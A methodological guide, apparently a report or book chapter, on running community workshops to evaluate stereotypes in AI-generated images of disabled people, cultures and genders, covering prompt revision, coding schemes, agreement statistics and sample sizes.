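*Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes 90-minute interviews in which ten people in the United States made a total of 119 pictures with DALL-E 3. The researchers told participants which disabilities to include but let them choose the scenes. Even after recognising a stereotype, participants struggled to write a prompt that removed it.

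One participant had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked an image generator for a blind woman pouring milk, then revised her prompt to describe the finger in the glass. After five pictures, none of which showed it, she said, "maybe it's not a thing." The generator's failure had led her to doubt what a blind person had told her. Facilitators should watch for this, and can tell participants at the start that a generator's failure to draw something is not evidence about how people live.

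Some edits helped, but they could also change what the picture showed. One participant asked for "a person with one arm", got people with casts or slings, and switched to "a person with a prosthetic arm". That is a sensible way to get a usable picture for a leaflet, but it doesn't resolve the original failure, because many people with one arm don't wear a prosthesis. The log should record the first request as unsuccessful even if the participant is satisfied with the later picture.

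Other failures may have come from the wording. Another participant wanted a blind person to have a white cane but asked for a "walking stick", which is a different object. Several people in this study knew little about the disability they had to depict, so their difficulties are weaker evidence about the generator than those of Bennett and colleagues' participants. In a workshop, a second person who knows the subject can suggest the right term, as long as the log records both wordings and who suggested the second.

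There is also evidence that changing prompts can help. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models rewrite prompts for the image models Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The rewritten prompts made the pictures significantly more diverse and reduced bias, which Peinl defines as an unfair deviation from population statistics. The method had limits with disability, and elaborate prompts sometimes led to pictures that differed from what the user wanted.

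These results are compatible because Peinl mainly measured who appears in the pictures, while the participants with disabilities judged how the pictures portrayed people. Users can change who appears by naming a gender or an ethnicity in the prompt. Accurate portrayal depends on details such as how somebody holds a cane, and extra words can't help much if the image model has never learned those details. Workshop organizers can therefore expect revision to correct some defaults quickly but have less success with misrepresentation.

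### When a correction brings in another stereotype

De Groote and Riccio held individual sessions in which ten artists of seven nationalities used the image model Stable Diffusion 3. In a questionnaire, each artist first named a scene or identity that they expected AI to misrepresent, stereotype or censor. They then described their ideal picture and the picture they expected AI to produce instead. The artists could make up to ten pictures, stopping earlier if they were satisfied or had run out of ideas.

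An artist from the gaming industry asked for "a female AI research expert" and got attractive, polished young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. The artist tried "No pretty face", "No white person" and "No glasses", but the pictures still had all three features. Adding "Japanese" to a longer prompt while otherwise keeping its structure did change the woman, but it now appeared to be dark outside the previously bright office. The artist connected this with a stereotype of Japanese people as overworked.

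That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. De Groote and Riccio print one picture for each version, and the website redrew the whole scene each time. Neither prompt specified the time of day, so the darkness could be chance. Both prompts described a woman "very focused" on her laptop at a messy desk, which might suggest a late night whatever her nationality. If many repetitions showed dark windows for the Japanese researcher and daylight for the other, the artist's suspicion would have much stronger support.

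The cafe owner is a better example because the prompt specified the feature that went wrong. A designer began with "cafe owner" and got smiling, pretty white people who looked promotional. The designer said real cafe owners are often tired. The next prompt described the owner of a nineteenth-century cafe in Turin, a woman in her thirties serving espresso. She wore glasses, a baseball hat and a hoodie, and looked tired after a long shift. The designer then made versions in which she was blonde, Latin American or Gambian.

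The prompt asked for a tired woman at work. The blonde women often smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American women were unsmiling and concentrated on their work. The designer concluded that the model glamorised white people and associated the others with labour. De Groote and Riccio call this a secondary bias, in which correcting one stereotype triggers another. But the unsmiling pictures were closer to what the designer had written. More precisely, the pictures matched the prompt for some women and not for others. Even that finding needs a fairer comparison, because "blonde" is a hair colour while "Gambian" is a nationality, and "Swedish" would have been a closer match. Removing "tired" from the prompt would also show whether the model gives Gambian women serious faces by default.

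Avoiding a word can fix one problem and cause another. An artist who asked for "a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono" got an anime drawing, and blamed the word "kimono". Asking for "a girl in Japanese traditional ethnic costume" gave a realistic picture, but the artist thought the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Someone who recorded only whether the picture was realistic would have counted this edit as a success.

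The failed "No glasses" instruction suggests that participants should describe what they want to see, such as "a Black woman" instead of "no white person". The artists put exclusions either in the prompt or in a separate box for unwanted features. In a prompt, the word "glasses" may steer the picture towards glasses despite the "no". If participants naturally write an exclusion, that version belongs in the log too, since other users will write the same thing.

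These cases can't show how often revision fails in ordinary use, because the artists chose subjects they expected to go wrong. They had also written down the stereotype they expected, so they were ready to notice it. One artist had avoided the word "prophet" because they feared getting a disrespectful caricature. Organisers who want to know about such omissions have to ask participants, because the log doesn't include prompts they decided not to write.

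### A series of sessions or a single afternoon

In the two-hour timetable, the paired prompts allow only one round of the revision routine, so a participant who finds something interesting has to stop just as the work gets useful.

Participants in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* had more time to generate images. Taylor and colleagues held ten one-hour online workshops over five weeks, two each week with the same content, and each of the 13 queer artists attended one each week. Between meetings, the artists could use DALL-E 3 and the chat model GPT-4 as much as they liked through the study's website. They made 2,092 attempts to generate pictures, or about 160 each. In the two-hour timetable, each person makes about 20 requests: four for each of three prompts, and eight for a pair.

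The extra time let participants follow up on one another's observations. One artist told the group that most of the police officers in the pictures she managed to get were women of colour, and that she had trouble getting anything critical of the police. Another artist then tried an anti-police slogan and reported that only about one request in 20 produced a picture, which at best showed people holding blank signs. In a single session, the group would probably not have followed up on the first observation.

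Even with time to revise their prompts, some artists could not overcome the generator's defaults. A Native American artist wanted pots in the style of Juan Quezada, whose work is highly asymmetrical. DALL-E 3 kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns, even after the artist added that there was no pattern and nothing repeated. Another artist asked GPT-4 over many turns for help with prompts for less symmetrical, less polished pictures, but still could not get them. These repeated failures are stronger evidence of a persistent default than a single failed edit, but only for the generator the artists used.

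Private use also varies widely between people. The most active artist made 713 attempts, about a third of the total, while another made 13.

The log had a more serious gap. The website saved every prompt but, for lack of space, none of the pictures, so the log can show that somebody edited a prompt six times but not whether the sixth version was any better. The artists' slides preserve some pictures, but people choose striking ones for slides. Researchers who want to study revision should save the pictures, even if only as smaller copies.

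A series of workshops is harder to run than a single one and attracts committed people. Two of the 15 artists who attended an introductory meeting dropped out after the first week, although nine of the remaining 13 came every week. The researchers paid participants $15 for each workshop and $5 for each piece of preparation. Weekly themes, such as writing a letter to an artist whose work had helped to train the models, may also have encouraged the artists to be critical. Taylor and colleagues say that most of the artists seemed more interested in auditing or breaking the models than in using them for art, so their prompts are a poor guide to everyday use.

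For many groups, two sessions a week apart would be a good compromise. Participants write and discuss their first prompts in the first session, revise them at home on a web page that saves both the prompts and the images, and bring one sequence of versions to the second. They need to know that the organisers can read everything they type at home, since people may try more personal subjects there than they would in the meetings.

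### Coaching during revision

Software can also suggest revisions. In *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) aimed to make people stop and think about their wording before the generator drew anything. They recruited 344 people online and asked each to generate a picture of any character. They randomly assigned participants to coaching on inclusiveness, coaching on writing more detailed prompts, or no coaching.

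Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for beautiful girls in a forest. The inclusive coach warned that the prompt defined female beauty mainly by looks and might objectify the characters, and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

People who had the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of bias than people who had none. They also felt more able to write effective prompts than either of the other groups. But both kinds of coaching made the experience more frustrating, and participants found the inclusive coaching less helpful. Some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and the tool issued a warning about "a cute toad". Some also complained that it warned them about bias and then produced a biased picture anyway.

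Participants reported gains in awareness and confidence, which is different from getting better pictures. In the disability study, people could recognise a stereotype and still be unable to remove it. In a separate experiment with 103 people in the same study, a one-page guide to disability stereotypes made participants less willing to use stereotyped pictures but also less confident in their judgement. Mack and colleagues suggest that the guide may have shown people how complicated the subject was. Confidence may therefore be a poor measure of whether a lesson has worked.

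Coaching participants on wording before the first picture would also hide the generator's defaults. Changing "beautiful girls" to "enchanting individuals" removes the gender, the probable age and the beauty from the request, so nobody would see what the generator did with the original wording. A coach, human or automatic, should wait until the first version is in the log. The facilitator can then ask "What would you change, and why?" before suggesting any wording. This also makes the participant less likely to feel scolded for an ordinary prompt.

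### Discussing the pictures without losing individual views

People can learn things in a discussion that change how they see a picture. In Mack and colleagues' experiment, one picture showed a woman with chronic fatigue syndrome at a post office. The researchers had classified it as inviting pity, but a participant with chronic fatigue liked it because the woman was out, clean and well dressed, and on some days such an errand feels impossible. Others in a group might not think of that until someone with the condition explains it.

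People can also disagree about what the same image means. DALL-E 3 drew a person with dyslexia staring at a book while letters swirled around. One participant thought this captured the confusion that people with dyslexia often face, while another objected that it reduced dyslexia to jumping letters. A workshop record that says only "the group found the picture stereotyped" would leave out this disagreement.

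The experiment also gives a reason to worry that workshop participants will defer to others. Participants rated ten pictures twice, and about half the participants saw an AI system's verdict on each picture before the second rating. When the verdict was wrong, people changed their ratings to agree with it slightly more than half the time. One participant raised the score of a stereotyped picture because the AI had found no stereotypes, while acknowledging that AI can make mistakes. The AI feedback had no statistically significant effect on ratings overall, and people may not respond to another participant's opinion as they do to an AI verdict. But people who defer to a short message on a screen may well defer to a confident person at their table, or to the facilitator.

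Writing private notes before the discussion preserves what each person saw. The queer artists similarly each prepared at least one slide before most meetings and presented it before the general discussion, so everybody had a turn. But they added their slides to a shared file, so later contributors could see earlier ones. Keeping paper notes face down until everyone has finished writing prevents this.

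A group of five can discuss one set of pictures in about 15 minutes. For the first three minutes, everyone writes in silence, putting what they see in one column and what they think of it in another. "The woman is looking down" belongs in the first column, and "she looks ashamed" in the second. Each person then reads out one note before anybody responds. The person who wrote the prompt goes last, because once the others hear "I wanted my grandmother's kitchen", they will judge the picture by that intention and may stop noticing other things.

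The facilitator can then ask whether anyone saw the picture differently, but should withhold their own opinion until the end. The group does not have to agree, and any formal judgement of the pictures needs written criteria anyway. Asking what someone knows that led to their reading is more useful than seeking agreement. For example, someone might point out that the writing on a Bangladeshi shop is in Hindi, which the others can check. Three people saying they now find the picture insulting because everyone else does shows only that they changed their minds.

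In the artists' second week, two participants discussed who decides what counts as "safe for work". A third said they had not considered before that the models could reinforce the dominant culture, and Taylor and colleagues found the same concern in every later workshop. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a conversation like this helped people recognise something they kept running into or gave the group a theme that shaped what they looked for next.

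After the discussion, participants can add to their notes in a different colour, with a few words on what changed their mind. This helps the organisers separate what people noticed on their own from what they agreed with after talking. Suppose two people in a group of five wrote that the doctors all looked rich, and all five agree after the discussion. The organisers should report that two people noticed it independently and three more agreed after discussion.

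## Deciding who judges the images and by what criteria

After the discussion, the organisers have notes in which one person has written "too posh" and another "marble floor". To compare such notes across groups, or to count anything, they need to code the prompts and pictures, which means assigning them to defined categories. A codebook lists the categories and gives a rule for borderline cases. The organisers record what each prompt asked for separately from what each picture shows, so that they can tell whether the writer or the generator supplied the marble floor.

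### Coding the prompt

Suppose a participant writes "a grandmother teaching a child to cook".

| Code | What it covers in this prompt |
|---|---|
| Stated | A grandmother, who is therefore a woman. A child. A cooking lesson |
| Implied | The grandmother is old enough to have a grandchild. There is something to cook |
| Open | The child's gender, and whether the two are related. Skin colour, dress and disability for both. The country, the room, the dish, the family's wealth, the mood |

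Coders tend to call a feature implied when they merely expect it. They can test this by asking whether a picture without the feature would contradict the prompt. If the prompt asks for a grandmother, a picture of a woman who looks 20 would contradict it. White hair is left open, because a grandmother can be 50 and have black hair.

Two people should code each prompt separately, before they see its pictures. After seeing four pictures of women in aprons, a coder can start to think an apron is part of what "grandmother" means.

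### Coding four pictures

This short codebook has six questions with fixed answers and one for free text. The four pictures are invented.

| Question and permitted answers | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's apparent age: under 30, 30–59, 60 or over, unclear | 60 or over | 60 or over | 60 or over | Under 30 |
| Child's perceived gender: girl, boy, unclear | Girl | Girl | Unclear, seen from behind | Girl |
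| Woman's perceived skin tone: lighter, medium, darker, unclear | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter | Darker |
| Disability aid: name it, or "none visible" | None visible | Walking stick | None visible | None visible |
| Who handles the food: woman, child, both, neither | Both | Woman | Both | Woman |
| Place: fitted kitchen, other room, outdoors, unclear | Fitted kitchen | Fitted kitchen | Fitted kitchen | Outdoors |
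| How are they shown? One sentence | Both laugh in warm light | The child looks up at her | They lean over a bowl | Both look serious, in smoke |

The woman's age in picture 4 is an error and not part of a default, because the prompt implied someone older. The coders may disagree about picture 2, since the child touches nothing and one of them might say no lesson is taking place. They can settle this with a rule, for example that a child who watches the woman or the food is being taught, and then recode the earlier pictures.

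Picture 4 is also the only one with a darker-skinned woman and the only one set outdoors. Totals for each question would not show that these features occur together, so the organisers need to keep each picture's codes together. They can test the link later with more pictures.

### Gender, ethnicity and disability in a generated person

A generated person has no identity that anyone could check. Coders can only record how the figure looks to them, so the codebook should use the label "perceived woman" instead of "woman". Coders should record these perceptions before they see the prompt, because someone who knows that it included "nurse" may more readily see a woman in an ambiguous figure.

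Coders also need an "unclear" option. Without one they will guess, and their guesses may well follow the stereotype that the workshop is looking for. The report should then show the unclear cases. If 100 pictures contain 55 perceived men, 25 perceived women and 20 unclear figures, the share of women is between 25% and 45%. Dropping the unclear figures gives 31% and hides that range.

Ethnicity is harder to judge, because what people can recognise depends on what they know. For *Back to the Communities*, evaluators from Kazakhstan found Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Russian and other elements mixed into pictures of their own country. An outsider might have coded the same pictures as "Central Asian" and seen no problem. It is safer for general coders to match skin tone to a printed scale and describe the clothes and any writing, and to let people who know the group decide whether the picture shows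 it.

Many disabilities are invisible, so an image with no visible sign of disability may still show a disabled person. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* that dwarfism is inseparable from how a person looks, while a picture often needs an object such as a cane to show that somebody is blind. But these objects can also be part of a stereotype. A staff member of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments struggled to find a single picture online that avoided stereotypes such as the white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. A generator that drew that man every time would score perfectly on a checklist of visible signs of blindness.

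### Counting features or interpreting pictures

Researchers disagree about how much of the judging can be done with a codebook. Counting lets other people check the result and repeat the count on a newer model. It can reveal a shift from 30 women in 100 pictures to 45, which nobody would notice when discussing four pictures. It also gives developers a target. *Back to the Communities* criticizes rankings but accepts that they are powerful tools for raising awareness and encouraging companies to fix problems.

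The opposing view is that a checklist cannot capture a picture's meaning. Qadri and several colleagues argued in 2025 for "thick" evaluation, in which people from the culture depicted interpret pictures together and explain their reactions. They hold that representation has no fixed right answer because people keep contesting and renegotiating it. Their categories, as Thieme and colleagues list them, are incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation. A codebook can handle some errors and omissions, but connotation depends on the viewer's own experience and associations.

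Two participants in the *Back to the Communities* workshops disagreed about a picture generated from a prompt for African children engaging with technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant was reminded of the images that aid organisations distribute, and found the children "very regimented" compared with those in the picture for the unspecified prompt, who seemed to be in a museum. Asking both participants how many children there were and what they were holding would not have revealed this disagreement.

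Thick evaluation is expensive, and its results are difficult to compare. A second group might reach a different reading, and nobody could say whether the generator or the group had changed. The sensible course is to count what is countable and keep interpretation for questions that need it, which also settles whose judgement to ask for:

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Who and what is in the picture? | Any two people trained on the codebook |
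| Is this what the writer meant? | The person who wrote the prompt |
| Are the clothes, tools or customs right? | People who use or practise them |
| Does the picture demean a group? | Several members of that group |

Outsiders are a poor substitute for group members in the last two rows. Thieme and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it to realistic ones. Group members can hold stereotypes too, so their answers still need interpretation.

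### The workshops that gave up on a checklist

*Back to the Communities* set out to build a benchmark, a standard test for ranking image generators. It first compiled a long list, from 27 publications, of the things researchers use to stand for culture, such as food, clothing and festivals. Its 34 participants, most of them self-described experts, then met in three two-hour online workshops in March and April 2025.

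Participants first worked in groups to complete prompts such as "generate an image of X" for Google's Gemini. "Standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Most people thought this was a problem, though some accepted that a vague prompt needs a default, as long as it isn't always a Western one. A man from Myanmar reported that even detailed prompts had never given him a recognisable picture of Rohingya culture.

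The groups then extended the list, adding hairstyles, tribal marks and the way people walk. But when the team asked how to turn it into a test, several participants, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against any universal test because the right picture depends on its use and on what the assessor knows. A costume that is wrong for a history book might suit a fantasy novel. Others feared that relying on numbers could skew an assessment by leaving out how a community feels. A checklist would also miss the reaction of one woman from Switzerland, who found all the pictures "kind of off" but could not explain why.

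These objections are persuasive, but they came from people who study culture for a living and have practice in interpreting pictures. Ordinary users might have preferred a list.

The team dropped the benchmark and wrote a six-step protocol:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. The group fixes the wording of the prompts.
3. Each evaluator writes down what the pictures should and should not include.
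4. Somebody generates at least three pictures for each prompt.
5. Each evaluator rates every picture. Three questions ask whether it answers the prompt, reflects real life and makes sense as a whole. Two ask for any stereotypes and demeaning connotations, and two more ask about satisfaction and emotional reaction.
6. The evaluators discuss the pictures together.

The team tried this with 13 prompts for each of eight countries, which gave 312 pictures. In each group, a researcher from the country worked with about two other people, 16 in all. They rated the downloaded files, where faces or clothes sometimes differed slightly from the on-screen versions. Organisers who copy the protocol should have everyone judge the same saved file.

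Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and demeaning connotations in about half of those. It was wise to ask about the two separately, since the Swiss evaluators found every picture of their country stereotyped but none demeaning. This was because the pictures matched the idealised image that Switzerland presents to tourists. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of theirs demeaning. Even a prompt for the capital, Kampala, produced rural scenes and poor people, and one evaluator worried that such pictures would keep visitors away.

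The emotional ratings could mislead on their own. The Irish group gave fairly positive scores to pictures of families and laughed at how many contained alcohol, but in the discussion they talked about the same pictures as an accumulation of small insults.

### What a low agreement score means

The team used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much evaluators from the same country agreed. Alpha compares the evaluators' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if all their answers were shuffled at random. It is 1 if the evaluators never disagree, 0 if they disagree as much as the shuffled answers would, and negative if they disagree more. On a five-point scale, the team's version treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

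Alpha measures how much judges agree beyond what would be expected if their answers were shuffled, so it can be low even when they agree on most pictures. For example, two judges might answer "Is this demeaning?" for ten pictures and agree on eight. If half of all their answers are "yes", alpha is about 0.62. If each judge says "yes" only once, about different pictures, they still agree on eight, but alpha is about −0.06. This is because nearly every answer is "no", so shuffled answers would agree most of the time too.

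The average alpha over the seven questions ran from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani one. Ireland had 0.42, Kazakhstan 0.36, Switzerland 0.29, Uganda 0.28, Mexico 0.19 and South Korea 0.01. By the usual standards for coding these are low scores, and a researcher who was counting hats would rewrite the codebook. Here the discussions suggested that some of the disagreement was informative:

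- In the Swiss group, alpha for whether the pictures made sense was −0.26. The only Swiss German gave low scores to people in Bavarian lederhosen, which are German, while the French-speaking Swiss had not noticed the mistake.
- In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator called several pictures demeaning. She objected to the double eyelids, which she connected with the pressure in South Korea to look a certain way.
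- In the Nigerian group, two men were content with a picture that the only woman found demeaning. She was also the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria.

The Irish and Pakistani groups, which agreed more, each consisted of women of similar ages. The team concludes that groups of similar people agree more and that mixed groups reveal more differences. That is plausible, but groups of about three people are too small to separate the effect of age from that of gender, residence or temperament. In the Nigerian group, for example, the same person differed from the others in both gender and residence.

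Some of the scores also reflect how alpha is calculated. The Nigerian evaluators flagged only 3% of pictures as demeaning, so they must have agreed about nearly all of them, yet alpha for that question was 0.00. In the Swiss group, everyone gave the same answer for every picture on the stereotype question, and likewise on the question about demeaning content. Alpha compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Both are zero when all the answers are identical, so alpha is undefined and the reported scores of 1.00 are a convention. Without those two questions, the Swiss average falls from 0.29 to about 0.01.

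A workshop should therefore report the plain counts beside alpha and ask the judges for their reasons. If a judge changes a rating after learning that lederhosen are Bavarian, the disagreement came from missing knowledge. If two judges know the same facts and still disagree about whether a picture is insulting, the organisers should report the split, because a majority vote would hide the view of the one judge who still lives in the country. The report should give the count, for example "one of three found it demeaning", and say who thought so and why.

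### Turning judgements into a rubric

People must repeat discussions like these every time a company releases a model. Three projects led by Microsoft researchers have tried to record a community's judgement in a form that others can reuse.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* required the least from participants. The 27 participants were ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each attended an hour-long online workshop and received £75 in the UK or 500 rupees in India. They looked at 10 or 16 pictures of an object, some generated and some real photographs, and said whether each picture could represent the object to the public. They then listed what mattered most in a good picture.

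The researchers turned these answers into a rubric of yes/no criteria for each of six objects. A picture of a guide cane, for example, must show a long, straight stick with white sections and a tip. The cane must not be deformed, have a curved handle, or look like a wooden walking stick or a striped candy cane. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

Participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille, have either an ordinary or a braille keyboard. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasises touch. The researchers also asked the AI model GPT-4o to write its own rubric, which required a display for visual feedback, a feature that is useless to a blind person.

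When a researcher judged the workshop pictures using the community rubrics, the judgments matched the majority opinion among participants for over 80% of the pictures. This is a weak test because the rubrics came from those same participants' opinions. Participants had disagreed on a third of the pictures, and the researchers left out criteria that divided them, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. The researchers acknowledge that this risks repeating the dominant view within a community.

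They then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object. It agreed with a researcher's verdicts on 78% to 88% of pictures. That sounds good until one compares it with a judge that fails every picture without looking:

| Object | Pictures the researcher passed | GPT-4o agreed with the researcher | Agreement from failing every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
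| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o clearly beat the blind rule only for the guide cane. It was good at colours, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But it was compared with one researcher's verdicts, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the scores matched the community's judgement of the new pictures.

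A small workshop can still use the method without automating it. Participants can write five to ten criteria at the end of a session, and two participants can apply them by hand when the next version of the generator is released. The group should keep a separate list of the criteria it could not agree on.

### Libraries of good photographs

Thieme and colleagues asked much more of participants. They worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead from each organisation worked three days a week for three months, under a contract that included financial support. Participants used and helped to shape the Community Library Creator, software that helps a community turn a general wish to be shown well into a set of examples that a computer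 can use.

Each lead began by pinning up about ten good photographs and explaining why they chose them. They arranged their main themes as an imaginary magazine, consulted members, and collected a library of 400 photographs with notes on why each one mattered. Finally, they rated about 300 generated pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

Consulting members changed the criteria. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments worried that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes, but did not want to exclude rural people. The lead then travelled to rural areas, met many visually impaired farmers, and added farming to the library as a form of work. Judges using a rubric based only on the Nairobi meeting might have given pictures of farming lower scores.

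The ratings drew on knowledge that a general codebook would not contain. The lead for the Kenyan short-stature organisation gave a low rating to a picture of someone on a stool at a blackboard, because the person looked like a child and the stool lacked the extra step that keeps people from falling. Thieme and colleagues did not test an automated scorer, so the study's results are the libraries, the ratings and an account of how the communities made their decisions.

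### Scorers trained on one person's ratings

A follow-up study, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), introduced the automated test. For each of the same three organisations, the researchers trained a small AI model, called a community scorer, on the project lead's ratings to predict the rating of a new picture. The leads then rated 90 to 120 further pictures, made from prompts such as "a blind person cooking", to check the predictions.

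The check used Kendall's tau, which measures how often the scorer and the lead put pairs of pictures in the same order. A tau of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, 0.22 means the same order for about 61% of pairs, and 0.50 means 75%. LLaVAScore, in the table, is a ready-made measure of how well a picture fits its prompt.

| Organisation | Community scorer | LLaVAScore | Same model without the training |
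|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Training on the lead's ratings clearly helped. The scorers also did better than LLaVAScore in all three cases, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scorers' agreement with the leads was modest for the American organisation and poor for the Kenyan vision impairment organisation.

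People don't always rate the same picture the same way. The lead for vision impairment rated some pictures again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had an agreement of 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger differences count more. Several ratings changed because the lead noticed errors missed the first time, such as a wrongly used cane. The scorer's agreement with the lead on new pictures was 0.24, so the lead's inconsistency explains only some of their disagreement.

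All these figures measure agreement with one person. The researchers defend this by arguing that each lead had spent months working out priorities with members and had earned the authority to speak for them. A lead's ratings are a better basis than a stranger's, but the study did not check whether other members would have given the same ratings. In *Back to the Communities*, people within the same national group disagreed, which is a reason to expect that some members would have rated the images differently.

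The leads gave each picture a single score because they had struggled with separate questions in early trials. They could not consistently judge how a person was portrayed when the picture itself was poor, or decide whether it was worse to make a disabled adult look like a child or to leave out the disability. A single score is quicker and lets the lead decide what matters, but a developer can tell what to fix from a failed criterion in a rubric and not from a score of 2.

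The scorers were more useful for filtering pictures than for measuring them. The special training cut the share of bad-rated pictures that the model let through from 95–100% to 20–50%, while the model still let through 69% to 90% of the good ones. The researchers had tried to spare the leads the most offensive pictures, such as blind people in blindfolds or people with dwarfism drawn with pointed ears. They therefore warn that nobody has validated the scorers for detecting extreme harms. A workshop that gets such a picture will still need people to judge it.

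## Testing an apparent default by generating more images

If a participant asks for "a doctor talking to a patient" and all four pictures show a male doctor, the organisers have reason to investigate further, but they can't yet say how often the generator draws men. A generator that draws the doctor as a man 90% of the time produces four men in about 66% of sets, while one that does so half the time still produces four men in about 6% of sets. If 20 participants each generate one set of four with a balanced generator, the chance that at least one of them gets four doctors of the same gender is about 93%.

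Participants also look at much more than gender. Suppose they notice ten unrelated features, such as whether the doctor wears glasses, and each is equally likely to go either way. About 74% of sets of four images would then be uniform in at least one feature. People notice and discuss uniform sets, so the discussion will make the generator look more uniform than it is. The remedy is repeated generation, which means running the same prompt many times and counting the results.

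### How many pictures are enough

A 95% interval is the range of true rates that a count leaves plausible. For four men out of four, it runs from about 40% to 100%. The lower end is 40% because a generator that drew men 40% of the time would still produce four in a row about once in 40 tries. The range narrows as the number of pictures grows:

| Pictures | Men | 95% interval for the true share of men |
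|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

The first row uses the exact method, which suits very small counts. The others use Wilson's formula, which works well even when a share is close to 0% or 100%. Free online calculators offer both. Fifty pictures are a sensible minimum because they clearly separate a strong default from an even split. To halve the width of the interval, the organisers need about four times as many pictures.

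These intervals account only for chance, not for coding mistakes or a product update halfway through the test. They are also valid only if each picture is an independent draw, which is roughly true of 50 separate requests in new chats. The 50 pictures may look very similar, but that is a finding about the generator and doesn't reduce the sample size.

### Many pictures from a few people

A workshop with 20 participants and 12 pictures each produces 240 pictures. Pictures from the same participant tend to be alike, because they come from the same few prompts and the same interests. Someone who works on a building site, for example, may contribute 12 pictures of men in helmets. If researchers pool all 240 pictures and report that, say, 60% of the people in them are men, a margin of error of about 6 percentage points would be too small, because it treats the pictures as independent.

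Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two pictures from one participant are no more alike than pictures from different participants, and 1 if all of a participant's pictures give the same answer. Dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of pictures per participant, gives the number of independent pictures that would carry as much information. With 12 pictures per participant and an *r* of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 240 pictures carry as much information as about 56 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 13 points.

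More pictures from the same people add little information. If each of the 20 participants made 50 pictures, the 1,000 pictures would provide as much information as about 64 independent ones. Forty participants making 12 pictures each would provide the equivalent of about 112. These figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between pictures from the same participant, which is only an illustration. Organisers can estimate the correlation from their own log if it records who wrote each prompt.

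One person's prompts can be very similar even when that person is free to vary them. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to look for problems in an image model's pictures. Prompts written by the same participant in one session had an average similarity of 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because everyone began from an assigned prompt and many stayed close to it to make comparison easier. The score compares wording and can't be used as *r* in the formula, but it shows why ten prompts from one person are a poor substitute for one prompt from each of ten people.

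### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

An overall share can look balanced even when no single prompt gives varied results. If 25 prompts produced only men and another 25 only women, the total would be half and half, but anyone who used one of those prompts would see only one gender.

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) describe a test of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image model that researchers still use. A standard list of prompts about occupations produced 53% men. The researchers explain that the individual occupations lean towards men or women, and that these leanings cancel out in the average.

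*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) counted the defaults of two commercial generators and shows the same problem twice. It used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, each followed by the word "photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in January 2026, each produced 400 pictures per prompt, and software classified the faces. The table gives the share classified as men.

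| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99% | 14% |
| an individual | 92% | 10% |
| a person | 64% | 1% |
| someone | 28% | 0.5% |
| All four together | 71% | 6% |

OpenAI's model mostly drew men, and Google's almost always drew women. Across all 3,200 pictures, 38.5% of the people were men. Someone who saw only that figure might miss the difference between the models and conclude that image generators lean slightly towards women.

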